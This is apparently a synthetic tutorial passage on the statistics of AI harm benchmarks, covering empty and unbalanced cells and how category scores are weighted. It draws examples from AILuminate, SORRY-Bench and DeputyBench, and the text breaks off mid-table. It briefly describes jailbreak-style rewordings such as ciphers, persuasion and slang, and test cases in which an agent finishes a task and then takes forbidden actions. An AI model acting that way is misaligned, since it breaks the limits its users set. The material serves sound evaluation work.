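# Empty and unbalanced cells in factorial designs for AI safety benchmarks

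## Harm benchmarks as crossed designs

A harm benchmark is a set of prompts that testers send to an AI model to measure how often its responses violate a stated safety standard. Each prompt belongs to a hazard, such as hate, self-harm or violent crime. A human or automatic judge labels each response as violating or not, and the share of violating responses is the model's violation rate. Publishers usually report this rate for all prompts together and for each hazard.

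Most safety benchmarks take this form or a similar one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. They recommend calling such a proportion an observed frequency rather than a probability, because it describes a model's resistance to one set of prompts.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large example. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official testing. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. A group of language models labels the responses, and the score is the fraction labeled unsafe, or violation rate. Grades from Poor to Very Good depend on how this rate compares with a reference system's, while Excellent requires a rate of at most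 0.1%. MLCommons now offers the test in English and French.

AILuminate scores each hazard on the responses to prompts assigned to it, whatever those responses contain. If a response to a defamation prompt helps with a nonviolent crime, the violation counts under defamation. Hazard is therefore a property of the prompt, usually one of several. AILuminate's prompts also represent two user personas. The naive user asks for hazardous material outright, while the knowledgeable user knows a little about AI safety and might pose as a safety researcher. The prompt suppliers had to spread their work evenly over hazards and personas, which puts about 500 prompts in each of the 24 combinations. MLCommons encouraged them to label rhetorical style but did not require it, so it is impossible to tell from the required labels whether the styles are also spread evenly.

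### Factors, cells and margins

A factor is a property used to classify prompts, such as persona, and its levels are the values it takes, such as typical or malicious user. A crossed design combines the levels of one factor with those of others, and each combination is a cell. The design is balanced when every cell holds the same number of observations and unbalanced otherwise.

Some safety studies plan their cells deliberately. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) creates eight cells by crossing three factors: single-turn or multi-turn conversation, evidence-based or alternative treatment, and positive or negative framing of the question. Few harm benchmarks are laid out this neatly, but their prompts still fall into cells, even if nobody planned them.

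A hypothetical benchmark crosses two hazards (hate and privacy) with two personas (typical and malicious user) and has 100 prompts in each of the four cells. The violation rates in both tables below are invented.

*Invented rates, no interaction*

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Privacy | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Both hazards | 4% | 14% | 9% |

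*Invented rates, with an interaction*

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Privacy | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Both hazards | 4% | 14% | 9% |

The figures along the right and bottom edges are the table's margins. Each margin averages over a factor, so it doesn't show how results vary with that factor. A category score is a margin. The 7% for hate averages over personas, and in a real benchmark it would also average over styles and languages.

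A main effect is the difference between two levels of a factor after averaging over the other factors. Here the main effect of persona is 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points, and the main effect of hazard is 11 − 7 = 4 points. These main effects are the same in both tables.

The cells are where they differ. In the first table a malicious user raises the violation rate by 10 points for either hazard. In the second, the rise is 2 points for hate and 18 for privacy. This is an interaction: a difference between levels of one factor that changes with the level of another. Its size is the difference between the differences:

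(20 − 2) − (8 − 6) = 16 points.

All the margins are the same for both models, so category scores cannot distinguish them. Privacy is the weaker category in the second set of scores, but for typical users hate is worse (6% against 2% for privacy).

Whether two factors interact depends on the scale of measurement, so an analyst who reports no interaction has to name the scale. The first table shows no interaction in percentage points, but it does show one in ratios, because the malicious persona multiplies the hate rate by six and the privacy rate by less than three.

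Sometimes the purpose of a design is to measure an interaction. In the cancer study, the dangerous conversations are those that promote alternative treatments or cast doubt on evidence-based ones, so identifying them requires both treatment type and framing. The contrast between dangerous and harmless conversations is exactly the interaction of these two factors, and averaging over either one would erase it.

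Broader safety tests also show signs of interactions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes crossed five harm categories with ten languages on two models. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but the size of the gap varied with the type of harm. The institutes call the findings indicative because they rest mostly on single runs and translations of uneven quality. The design was also unbalanced, with 251 prompts for jailbreaking and 100 for violent crimes, and some languages had only partial translations.

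### What a score is supposed to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst wants a score to estimate, defined for a particular mix of prompts. In the invented tables, "the hate violation rate" becomes an estimand only when the analyst specifies the mix of users, such as equal shares of typical and malicious users.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) makes the same point about software agents. An agent's raw success rate on a coding benchmark is a valid score for that benchmark's mix of tasks. Giving every code repository equal weight measures something different from the same runs, and the result may differ.

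A second ambiguity is whether a score describes only the prompts in the file or similar prompts as well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the population. For harm benchmarks, accuracy across the population is usually of more interest, because a deployed model will face prompts that aren't in the benchmark.

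Balance hides some of this ambiguity. When all cells are the same size, pooling the hate responses gives the same figure as averaging the hate cells. When cell sizes are unequal, the two figures can differ. In *Deconstructing Type III*, a paper on a standard method for analysing unbalanced tables, LaMotte (2017) notes that "main effect" has one precise meaning in a balanced design but several competing ones in an unbalanced design.

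### Unbalanced, thin, empty and zero

A table with 900 prompts in one cell and 100 in another is unbalanced, but each cell may still give a usable estimate of its own rate. Imbalance becomes a problem when someone combines the estimates without saying how.

A thin cell has too few independent prompts to give a useful estimate of its rate on its own. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports how often conversations with simulated users in crisis contained at least five red flags, with 10 trials for each combination of persona, platform and crisis stage. At the stage where the user was planning suicide, Grok reached 100% for every persona, while the rates for Gemini, GPT and Claude were lower and varied between personas. Grok's result is hard to attribute to chance because it repeats across personas. The variation within the other three is harder to interpret,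 because a rate based on 10 trials moves in steps of 10 percentage points and has a standard error of about 16 points if the true rate is near one half. Some of the apparent interaction between platform and persona could therefore be noise.

The number of cases a category needs depends on the question. *ICAT* (2026), a test of how well video-generating models predict physical accidents, sorts 909 cases into seven hazard categories. The smallest, laser and radiation, has 27 cases, which the paper describes as too few for a stable ranking of the hazards by difficulty. But 27 cases would be plenty to show that a model fails at least sometimes.

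An empty cell has no scored responses, so its violation rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). Analysts often confuse it with a cell in which the judge scored responses and found no violations, which has an observed rate of 0%.

The second invented table shows how the confusion can distort a score. If nobody had written the privacy prompts for malicious users, the privacy score would be based on typical users alone. It would fall from 11% to 2% with no change in the model, and privacy would look much safer than hate. If a spreadsheet also filled the empty cell with a zero and averaged the two cells, the same model would score 1%.

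Published tables do not always distinguish an observed zero from an undefined value. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, breaks down unsafe successes, the runs in which a robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. It sensibly uses a dash for a rule that does not apply in a cell. One model had no unsafe successes in 200 runs on one group of tasks, which is an observed zero. But the same row prints 0 for each applicable rule's share of the violations in unsafe successes. Those shares are undefined because there were no unsafe successes.

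A measured violation rate of 0% is more informative when it is based on more prompts. A model that violates on one prompt in five has about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of showing no violations on seven independent prompts, but a negligible chance on 100. Both results would appear as "0%", so the number of prompts belongs next to the rate.

### Why the cells run out

Thin and empty cells are hard to avoid because every new factor multiplies the number of cells. Take 12 hazards, 3 personas, 10 prompt styles and 5 languages:

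12 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 1,800 cells.

A set of 12,000 prompts sounds large. Spread perfectly evenly over these cells, it leaves fewer than 7 prompts in each.

| Factors crossed | Cells | Prompts per cell, if even |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 12 | 1,000 |
| Hazard, persona | 36 | 333 |
| Hazard, persona, style | 360 | 33 |
| Hazard, persona, style, language | 1,800 | 6.7 |

Adding another factor with two levels, such as single-turn versus multi-turn conversation, would halve the last figure again. Putting 100 prompts in each of the 1,800 cells would take 180,000 prompts, with a response and a judgement per prompt for each model. Five languages is also a small selection. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier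 Model Forum, an industry body.

A balanced design can still have very little data in each cell. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes tests of 14 models on a balanced sample covering 335 narrowly defined risks, four languages and two forms of prompt, one plain and one opening with an appeal to authority. This gives 2,680 cells with one prompt each. The prompts are also not independent, since the non-English ones are translations. The sample can support marginal estimates, such as a useful average over risks for each language, which draws on 670 prompts. A claim about one risk in one language would rest on only two.

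Real benchmarks are seldom this even. Some combinations are easier to write prompts for than others, some make no sense, and budgets run out, so some cells end up with hundreds of prompts and others with none.

An analyst who reads a benchmark as a crossed design should work roughly in this order. The first step is to count the prompts in each cell and record why the empty ones are empty. The analyst then states what each category score estimates and reweights the score if it reflects the wrong mix of prompts. For cells with few prompts, the choice is between borrowing information from related cells and writing more prompts. For empty cells, the analyst works out which questions the filled cells can still answer, then decides whether to predict the missing results or only put bounds on their effect. Comparisons between models come last because they depend on all these choices.

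## Counting the cells and recording why they are empty

An auditor lists every factor and its levels from the benchmark's specification, then builds the full grid of combinations before opening the prompt file. This order matters because software that groups the file by hazard and persona returns rows only for combinations that occur in it, which makes a combination without prompts easy to overlook. In the full grid, that combination appears with a count of zero.

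The next step is to count prompts for every pair of factors. The hypothetical benchmark with 12 hazards, 3 personas, 10 styles and 5 languages has six pairs. Their tables have 311 cells in total, compared with 1,800 in the full grid, so a person can read through them in a few minutes. Large gaps, such as a persona that never appears with some hazard, usually show up in these tables.

Pairs can miss gaps, though. The following design is invented.

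| Hazard | Persona | Language | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Typical | English | 100 |
| Hate | Malicious | French | 100 |
| Privacy | Typical | French | 100 |
| Privacy | Malicious | English | 100 |

Each hazard occurs equally often with both personas and in both languages, and each persona occurs equally often in both languages, so all three pairwise tables are full and balanced. Yet four of the eight combinations of hazard, persona and language, including hate prompts from malicious users in English, are empty. The auditor therefore also counts the prompts in each combination of all the factors.

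Both counts then need to be repeated on the scored responses, separately for each model. A prompt in the file produces no score if the request times out or the judge returns no usable verdict, and these losses can differ between models. When prompts come from templates, it also helps to record how many distinct originals the prompts in each count came from, because near-copies add less information than separately written prompts.

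### The v0.5 counts

In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a proof of concept with 43,090 English prompts for seven hazards. They warn readers not to use it to assess real systems, and AILuminate has since replaced it, but it is still a good design to practise on because they published unusually detailed counts.

The prompts represent three personas. The typical user has no harmful intent but may touch on a dangerous subject. The malicious user wants to cause harm and asks basic questions about how to do it. The vulnerable user is at risk of self-harm. None of them uses jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

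| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Vulnerable user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 720 | 1,330 | none | 2,050 |
| Hate | 720 | 26,530 | none | 27,250 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 720 | 1,570 | none | 2,290 |
| Non-violent crimes | 720 | 1,810 | none | 2,530 |
| Sex-related crimes | 720 | 1,330 | none | 2,050 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 720 | none | 1,090 | 1,810 |
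| Violent crimes | 720 | 4,390 | none | 5,110 |
| All hazards | 5,040 | 36,960 | 1,090 | 43,090 |

Of the 21 cells, 14 have prompts and 7 are empty. Suicide and self-harm is the only hazard with prompts from vulnerable users and the only one with none from malicious users. Every hazard has the same number of prompts from typical users, but the number from malicious users varies widely, and hate prompts from malicious users make up 62% of the benchmark. Typical users therefore account for under 3% of the hate prompts but 35% of those on child sexual exploitation.

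The imbalance comes from how the team made the prompts. Experts wrote 725 short fragments, most describing a harmful activity and the rest a harmful viewpoint. The team then inserted the fragments into 32 sentence templates, so that one activity could become a request for instructions, a statement of intent or a confession. They also varied key terms for two hazards, substituting different protected groups for hate and different terrorist groups and actors for violent crimes. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the two large cells to this substitution, and the smaller differences to the number of subcategories in each hazard.

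For malicious users, there are 65 fragments for hate and 65 for child sexual exploitation. The hate fragments became 26,530 prompts, and the child sexual exploitation fragments became 1,330. Substituting the names of targeted groups made the hate cell about 20 times larger, but added no ideas beyond those names.

Vidgen and colleagues also break the counts down by 13 types of interaction, such as asking how to do something or saying that one has already done it. This third factor makes a grid of 273 cells, of which 182 have prompts and 91 are empty. Every hazard-persona cell with prompts has some for all 13 types, so the only gaps are those in the table above, each repeated 13 times. The hazard-by-interaction and persona-by-interaction tables have no gaps.

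The imbalance, however, gets worse. The smallest non-empty cells have 25 prompts and the largest have 5,000. Among hate prompts from malicious users alone, cells range from 40 to 5,000 prompts because the team did not substitute group names in every interaction type. An analyst who counted only by hazard and persona would see one large cell and might assume that every interaction type within it had many prompts.

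Counting rows in the prompt file is safer than multiplying out the design. Multiplication gives the right total for activities in the typical-user column, where 25 fragments in 24 templates make 600 prompts. It fails for viewpoints, because the published counts show 120 viewpoint prompts per cell whether the cell has 10 viewpoint fragments or 15, which the number of templates cannot explain.

v0.5 passes the check at the response stage. Vidgen and colleagues tested 13 models and collected 560,170 responses, which is exactly 13 × 43,090. An automatic judge scored every response, so all the models have the same counts and the runs introduced no new gaps.

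That holds only for violations. The typical users' prompts are harmless, so they could also help measure how often a model wrongly refuses a reasonable request. Vidgen and colleagues point this out but did not have the resources to judge wrongful refusals. Auditors therefore have to state which outcome they are counting, because the 5,040 typical-user prompts are seven empty cells for wrongful refusals.

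### Assigning a cause to each gap

After the empty cells are counted, each one needs a recorded cause, and five causes cover nearly all cases. The first two produce structural gaps, where the combination makes no sense or lies outside the benchmark's stated scope. The other three produce sampling gaps, where the combination makes sense but has no scored responses.

| Cause | Kind of gap | Evidence to keep |
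|---|---|---|
| The combination has no meaning | Structural | A sentence on why no sensible prompt could exist |
| The scope excludes it | Structural | The passage of the specification that excludes it |
| Prompts were hard to source | Sampling | Who tried, and how many prompts they obtained |
| Quality filters removed the prompts | Sampling | Counts before and after filtering |
| Nobody ran the prompts, or the runs failed | Sampling | A list of prompts without scores, by model |

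Gaps with no documented cause are best treated as sampling gaps until someone shows they are structural, because calling a gap structural removes it from the list of things to fix.

Meaningless combinations are common when a benchmark spans very different subjects. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,400 hazardous questions for 12 scientific disciplines. For the seven disciplines that deal with physical materials, it crosses controlled substances with stages of misuse, such as storage, and with technical obstacles. These combinations would be meaningless for law or economics, so the five non-material disciplines have a separate track that crosses scenarios with stages of an attack. Two smaller grids are better here than one large grid with many structural gaps.

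For the same benchmark, Li and colleagues started from 1,548 substances and identified three obstacles for each, with four stages of misuse. Writing one question for every combination would give 18,576 questions on substances alone. The benchmark has 2,400 across both tracks, so at least 87% of the substance combinations have no question of their own. These gaps may be reasonable, since many of the missing questions would be near-duplicates. But crossing factors to generate prompts doesn't guarantee that the finished benchmark covers every combination, so the questions in each cell still need to be counted.

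The seven gaps in v0.5 are all marked NA in the published table, but they don't all have the same cause. Vidgen and colleagues state that v0.5 considers vulnerable users only if they are at risk of suicide or self-harm, so vulnerable users are out of scope for the six other hazards. Those six gaps are structural for this version, though a later version could define vulnerability more widely to include, for example, people whom criminals are trying to recruit.

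The suicide and self-harm hazard has no malicious users, and the only explanation given is that the team did not cross every persona with every hazard, which only restates the gap. The combination makes sense, since someone might want help pushing another person towards self-harm or spreading the dangerous online challenges that the hazard includes. The empty cell looks like a sampling gap, so NA is a misleading entry for it.

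The number of empty cells also depends on which list of levels the auditor starts from. The v0.5 taxonomy has 13 hazards, but Vidgen and colleagues left out six of them, including privacy and defamation, because of feasibility constraints. A grid over all 13 has 39 cells, of which 25 are empty. Since they declare the six hazards out of scope for v0.5, a grid over the other seven fairly describes that version, though the full grid is more useful for planning the next one.

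Other gaps are hidden inside cells that contain prompts. Each v0.5 prompt had to fit exactly one hazard, to avoid counting it twice. As Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge, much of the concern about indiscriminate weapons involves terrorism, yet none of their weapons prompts include terrorists. Adding terrorist involvement as a factor would reveal this gap. Adding writing style would reveal another, because the prompts had to be in grammatical English without spelling mistakes. An audit can only reveal gaps in the factors it includes, so a reviewer should read the rules for writing prompts as well as the count tables.

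In *SORRY-BENCH*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had too few prompts in many categories because of both sourcing and filtering. To build a balanced test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, they sorted prompts from 10 earlier datasets into 44 fine-grained categories. The earlier datasets were unbalanced, with fraud and sexually explicit content each nearly three times as common as self-harm. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and low-quality prompts, many categories had too few left for a balanced set, so they wrote new prompts until each category had 10.

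Only 26 of the 440 prompts are identical to ones in the earlier datasets. Every category ends up with the same number of prompts, so the final counts don't show which categories ran short. A builder who keeps the counts from before and after filtering will know where good prompts are scarce, which is useful when the next version needs more.

### Gaps that disappear when levels are merged

Redefining a factor can remove a benchmark's empty cells without adding the missing prompts, as happened between v0.5 and AILuminate v1.0. On paper, the improvement is large. Each v0.5 hazard has between 1,810 and 27,250 prompts, while v1.0 has 1,000 per hazard in each set and no empty hazard-persona cells, even for the hazards that v0.5 left out.

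Part of the change from v0.5 to v1.0 is real, because MLCommons commissioned new prompts from three suppliers. But the persona columns are tidy largely because the definition of persona changed. Persona described what the user wants in v0.5, whereas in v1.0 it describes how much the user knows about getting past a model's safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues let each v1.0 persona cover both malicious and vulnerable users.

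| Version | Persona | User's intent | User's knowledge of AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 | Typical | No harmful intent | Not a defining feature |
| v0.5 | Malicious | Harm to others | Minimal |
| v0.5 | Vulnerable | Harm to self | Minimal |
| v1.0 | Naive | Malicious or vulnerable | Asks outright |
| v1.0 | Knowledgeable | Malicious or vulnerable | Basic |

Because each persona now includes both intents, the gaps from v0.5 can no longer appear. A supplier could meet the requirement of an even spread by filling the naive cell for suicide and self-harm with 500 prompts from vulnerable users and none from malicious ones, or by splitting the 500 equally. The metadata that MLCommons required from suppliers include persona, original language and whether a language model helped write the prompt, but no separate label for intent, so the mix of intents within each persona can't be determined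 from the required labels. The mix may also differ between hazards, since self-harm suggests vulnerable users much more readily than fraud does.

The v1.0 benchmark also drops the typical user. Its personas are all malicious or vulnerable, so it has no counterpart to the 5,040 harmless prompts in v0.5. That scope is legitimate for a test of violations, but someone who compares only the two count tables will see seven empty cells in v0.5 and none in v1.0, and may not notice that v1.0 has one fewer persona level.

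There is also a good argument for the redefinition. How a user asks probably affects a model's response, and v0.5 could not measure this because all its users were unsophisticated. But keeping both factors is better. With intent as a separate label, v1.0 would have 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 cells, and the auditor could ask about any that were empty.

The same problem occurs in a milder form with language. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to produce Hindi prompts with machine translation and human revision. It also asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization, to write Hindi prompts with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists, because the main suppliers had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. Tattle wrote 1,000 prompts for each of two hazards, hate and sex-related crimes, and did not cover the other 10. If a table has a single column for Hindi, translated prompts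 can fill those 10 cells and make the coverage look uniform. Adding the prompt's origin as a factor would show which hazards have only translated prompts.

A benchmark can also have prompts in a language but no results. In June 2026 the MLCommons page for AILuminate listed Chinese among the languages of the safety test, but it also listed Chinese and Hindi as still in development. It offers results only in English and French, so an audit of published scores should record Chinese and Hindi as not run.

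SORRY-Bench hides gaps in another way, by putting levels of different factors into one list. Xie and colleagues wrote the 440 base prompts as plain English instructions and then reworded each one in 20 ways, which added 8,800 prompts. Some rewordings change the style, for example to a question, slang or misspelled text. Others use persuasion, such as a logical appeal. The rest encode the prompt in a cipher or translate it into a language such as French, Tamil or Malayalam.

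With rewording treated as a single factor, the design is a good example of a complete, balanced factorial. The 44 categories and 21 versions (the original and 20 rewordings) make 924 cells with 10 prompts each. Each rewording starts from the same 440 requests, so it is easy to see how slang alone or translation alone affects refusals.

But style and language are separate properties of a prompt. Splitting them into two factors produces a very different table. Here is part of it.

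| Style | English | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| Question | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Slang | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Misspelled | 440 | 0 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues applied the rewordings one at a time, so prompts exist only along the top row and the left-hand column. No prompt is in Tamil slang or misspelled French. Plenty of people write in these ways, so those empty cells are sampling gaps. A few other empty cells are structural. For example, ASCII, one of the encodings, has no Tamil letters, so a Tamil prompt can't be written directly in ASCII codes.

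The empty cells are not a mistake, since Xie and colleagues set out to isolate each rewording and crossing everything would have multiplied the size of the benchmark. But readers could misdescribe the result. The benchmark covers slang and Tamil separately, not slang in Tamil, so any claim about the combination rests on an assumption rather than data.

### Gaps disguised in tables of results

Even when an audit of the prompts finds no problem, results tables can present an empty cell as a measurement, most crudely by printing a zero. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators rate the severity, from safe to high, of 1,250 prompts and the models' responses in four categories of harm. They tested how well two language models could reproduce these ratings, each with seven versions of the grading instructions. One of their measures is recall, the share of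 responses at a given severity level that the automatic grader assigns to that level.

The annotators found two medium-severity hate responses and no high-severity responses for either hate or self-harm. Recall for medium-severity hate is 0 out of 2 because the graders missed both responses in all 14 tests. This is a real result, but a weak one because it rests on only two responses. Recall for high-severity hate and self-harm is 0 out of 0, which is undefined. The tables show 0.000 for all three.

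Hu and colleagues give the number of responses next to each score, so a careful reader can tell an empty cell from a real zero. A script that averages the column will count the empty rows as zeros unless it is written to skip them. For one of the graders, average recall on hate is 36% over all four severity levels but 49% over the three that have responses. These figures measure grader performance, not violation rates. The study's summary scores avoid the problem because they pool the four categories, which leaves no severity level empty.

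These cells also show a limit of the five causes. The severity of a response is an outcome, so a builder cannot fill the cell simply by writing prompts for it. The study had 96 high-severity hate prompts, but no response reached that level. Vidgen and colleagues met a similar shortage when they sampled responses for human review. For each combination of hazard and model, they wanted up to 10 responses that the automatic judge had flagged as unsafe. That could have given 910 responses, but they got 660 because some models had fewer than 10 flagged responses for some hazards. A cell that is empty because the outcome did not occur needs its own label, such as "outcome not observed", so that nobody mistakes it for a failure to write prompts.

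Zhao and Lin (2026) handle empty cells better in the task table of *DEPUTYBENCH*. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents doing office work, such as paying invoices, act only when company records permit it. The tasks fall into six families and seven kinds of item, and 10 of the 42 combinations have a dash where a count would go. Five of the dashes are for tasks about leaking secrets. Readers cannot mistake a dash for a measured rate of zero, although it does not show why the cell is empty.

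Zhao and Lin's results also show why scored responses should be counted separately for each model. Most tasks come in pairs, with a suspicious request and a legitimate twin that the agent should complete. In some runs of the twins, the agent asked the user for verification and the benchmark had no reply ready. Zhao and Lin declared these runs void and left them out of the main scores. This excluded only 174 of 6,768 twin runs (2.6%) overall, but the number varied from 1 of 564 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 67 of 564 (12%) for GPT 6 Luna.

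A pooled count would make the uneven loss of runs across models look negligible. The loss also isn't random, because a run becomes void only if the agent chooses to check with the user. Zhao and Lin report that counting void runs as failures lowers completion rates by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points, depending on the model. An audit table with one row per model would have shown the uneven loss before anyone looked at the scores.

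A cell can also look safe because nobody checked it for harm. The first version of the DeputyBench scorer lacked harm checks for some tasks, including some of the legitimate twins. On those tasks, an agent could finish a permitted job, then do something forbidden, and still pass. Zhao and Lin tested the scorer on constructed cases, including 47 in which an agent completes the task and then oversteps. The first version scored 4 of these 47 correctly, and the current version scores 41 correctly. In the unchecked cells of the earlier results, "no harm found" was therefore partly a result of missing checks. A harm benchmark has the same problem if its judge does not recognize some type of violation or cannot read one of the languages.

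Finally, a benchmark can include prompts that no model has answered. Zhao and Lin built a set of 14 harder tasks and fixed its content in advance, but had not run it when they published, which they disclose among their limitations. Those cells are full in a count of tasks written but empty for all 12 models in a count of scored responses, and the cause to record is "not run".

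## What a category score estimates when cells are unequal

Vidgen and colleagues score each v0.5 hazard as the percentage of its prompts that draw an unsafe response. Every prompt counts equally, so a persona with more prompts has more influence on the score. The hate score therefore depends almost entirely on prompts from malicious users, whereas typical users have about a third of the weight in the child sexual exploitation score.

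Let n(h, p) be the number of prompts for hazard h and persona p, n(h) the hazard's total, and r(h, p) the violation rate in that cell. The raw category score is then:

raw score for h = Σₚ [n(h, p) / n(h)] × r(h, p)

The category score is a mean of the cell rates, weighted by each cell's share of the hazard's prompts. An analyst can use other weights in the same formula.

| Category mean | Weight on each persona | Question |
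|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Its share of the hazard's prompts | What fraction of the responses to this prompt file were violations? |
| Equal-weight mean | The same for every persona | What would the rate be if each persona sent equally many prompts? |
| Target-weight mean | A share that the analyst states | What would the rate be for a stated mix of users? |

### One model, five different raw scores

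Suppose a model has a violation rate of 0.5% for typical users and 4% for malicious users in every hazard. These rates are invented, but the prompt counts come from v0.5. The last column uses an invented target of 90% typical and 10% malicious users. The table leaves out suicide and self-harm because that hazard has no prompts from malicious users.

| Hazard | Malicious share of prompts | Raw score | Equal-weight mean | Target-weight mean |
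|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 97.4% | 3.91% | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Violent crimes | 85.9% | 3.51% | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 71.5% | 3.00% | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 68.6% | 2.90% | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Sex-related crimes | 64.9% | 2.77% | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 64.9% | 2.77% | 2.25% | 0.85% |

For hate, the raw score is (720 × 0.5% + 26,530 × 4%) / 27,250 = 3.91%. For child sexual exploitation, it is (720 × 0.5% + 1,330 × 4%) / 2,050 = 2.77%. From the raw scores alone, a reader would conclude that the model is about 40% more likely to fail on hate, although its cell rates are the same for both hazards. The raw scores rank the hazards by their share of malicious users.

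The other two means are the same for every hazard, as they should be for this model. They differ from each other (2.25% and 0.85%) because they describe different mixes of users. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the resulting mean depends on how the builders divide users into personas. If they had split malicious users into two personas with a 4% rate each, the equal-weight mean would rise to 2.83% with no change in the model or in any prompt.

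The invented rates differ in a realistic direction. Vidgen and colleagues found that malicious and vulnerable users got unsafe responses more often than typical users did, across most hazards and models. A hazard with a larger share of malicious users will tend to get a worse raw score for that reason alone.

Unequal cells could explain some of the published results. Vidgen and colleagues ran three candidate reference models and reported the highest violation rate among them for each hazard. That rate is 1.3% for hate and 0.9% for child sexual exploitation. A model with rates of 0.1% for typical users and 1.33% for malicious users in both hazards would produce these two scores. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the reference models handle hate worse.

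The persona mix can't explain why the 3.0% rate for sex-related crimes is so much higher than the rate for child sexual exploitation, because the two hazards have the same persona counts. None of the three candidates scored above 0.9% on child sexual exploitation, so whichever model scored 3.0% on sex-related crimes had a rate at least 2.1 points higher on that hazard. For at least one persona, that model's cell rates must differ between the two hazards.

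### Where the three means come from

Target weights have the longest history. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces them to an 1844 dispute about how to compare mortality between English districts. The actuary Neison pointed out that the districts had different age distributions, and recalculated the average age at death as if each district had London's age distribution. Epidemiologists now call this direct standardization. The target-weight mean is the same calculation with personas in place of ages and violations in place of deaths.

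Yates (1934) introduced equal weights to the analysis of crossed designs in *The analysis of multiple classifications with unequal numbers in the different classes*. He worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. The station's annual summary, *Statistical Methods and Results* (Rothamsted Research, 1934), notes that the standard analysis for equal groups needs considerable modification when the groups are unequal. It illustrates the problem with disease rates in towns classified by population and location.

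*Population contrasts* (Therneau, 2024) quotes a passage in which Yates estimates the average effect of one factor by taking the plain mean of the cell means over the other factor. A cell with 700 observations counts the same as one with 7. Yates recommends this for analysts who make no further assumptions. Therneau notes that Yates wrote mainly about which quantity to estimate, while later authors mostly cite his paper for its significance tests.

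The equal-weight mean now has several names. According to LibreTexts' *Unequal Sample Sizes*, the statistics program SPSS calls such adjusted means "estimated marginal means", while SAS calls them "least squares means". Searle, Speed and Milliken proposed "population marginal means" in 1980. Their term is more informative because it indicates that the mean refers to some population of cells. They assumed equal weights, but Therneau applies the term to any population that the analyst specifies.

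Fox (2008) objects that people use "marginal" in two quite different ways, and suggests "population conditional means" instead, in *lsmeans*, a message to a mailing list for users of the statistics language R. The margins of a table of counts usually pool the observations, as a raw category score does, whereas SPSS's marginal means adjust for the other factors. Anyone who finds a "marginal violation rate" in a benchmark report therefore needs to check how it weights the cells.

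LibreTexts uses made-up cholesterol data from ten people to show how much the choice of weights can matter. Four of the five people on a low-fat diet also exercised, compared with one of the five on a high-fat diet. Cholesterol fell by 22 units more in the low-fat group when each person counted equally, but by only 15.6 units more when exercisers and non-exercisers had equal weight within each diet. The 22-unit difference includes some of the effect of exercise.

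LibreTexts recommends weighting by cell size when the sizes reflect a real population, and weighting equally when they differ only by chance. The v0.5 counts fit neither case, because the size of the hate cell reflects the substitution of group names rather than chance or the number of malicious users. An analyst has to justify the weights on other grounds and accept that reweighting may reduce precision.

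### Splitting a gap into mix and cell rates

When two categories have different raw scores, an analyst can calculate how much of the gap comes from differences in their mix of prompts. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual method in 1955 to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. Keiding and Clayton give the formula, which also applies directly to a benchmark. Let a(p) and b(p) be the shares of persona p in categories A and B, and let r(A, p) and r(B, p) be the cell rates.

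score A − score B = Σₚ [r(A, p) − r(B, p)] × [a(p) + b(p)] / 2 + Σₚ [a(p) − b(p)] × [r(A, p) + r(B, p)] / 2

The first sum is the part due to cell rates. It compares the two categories persona by persona and weights each difference by the persona's average share. The second sum is the part due to mix.

In the main example, A is hate and B is child sexual exploitation. The cell rates match across the two categories, so the first sum is zero. The malicious share is 32.48 percentage points higher for hate, and the typical share is lower by the same amount. The second sum is therefore 0.3248 × (4 − 0.5) = 1.14 points, which is the whole gap between 3.91% and 2.77%.

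The method is more useful when both parts are present. In the next example, also with invented rates, the model does worse on child sexual exploitation for both personas.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
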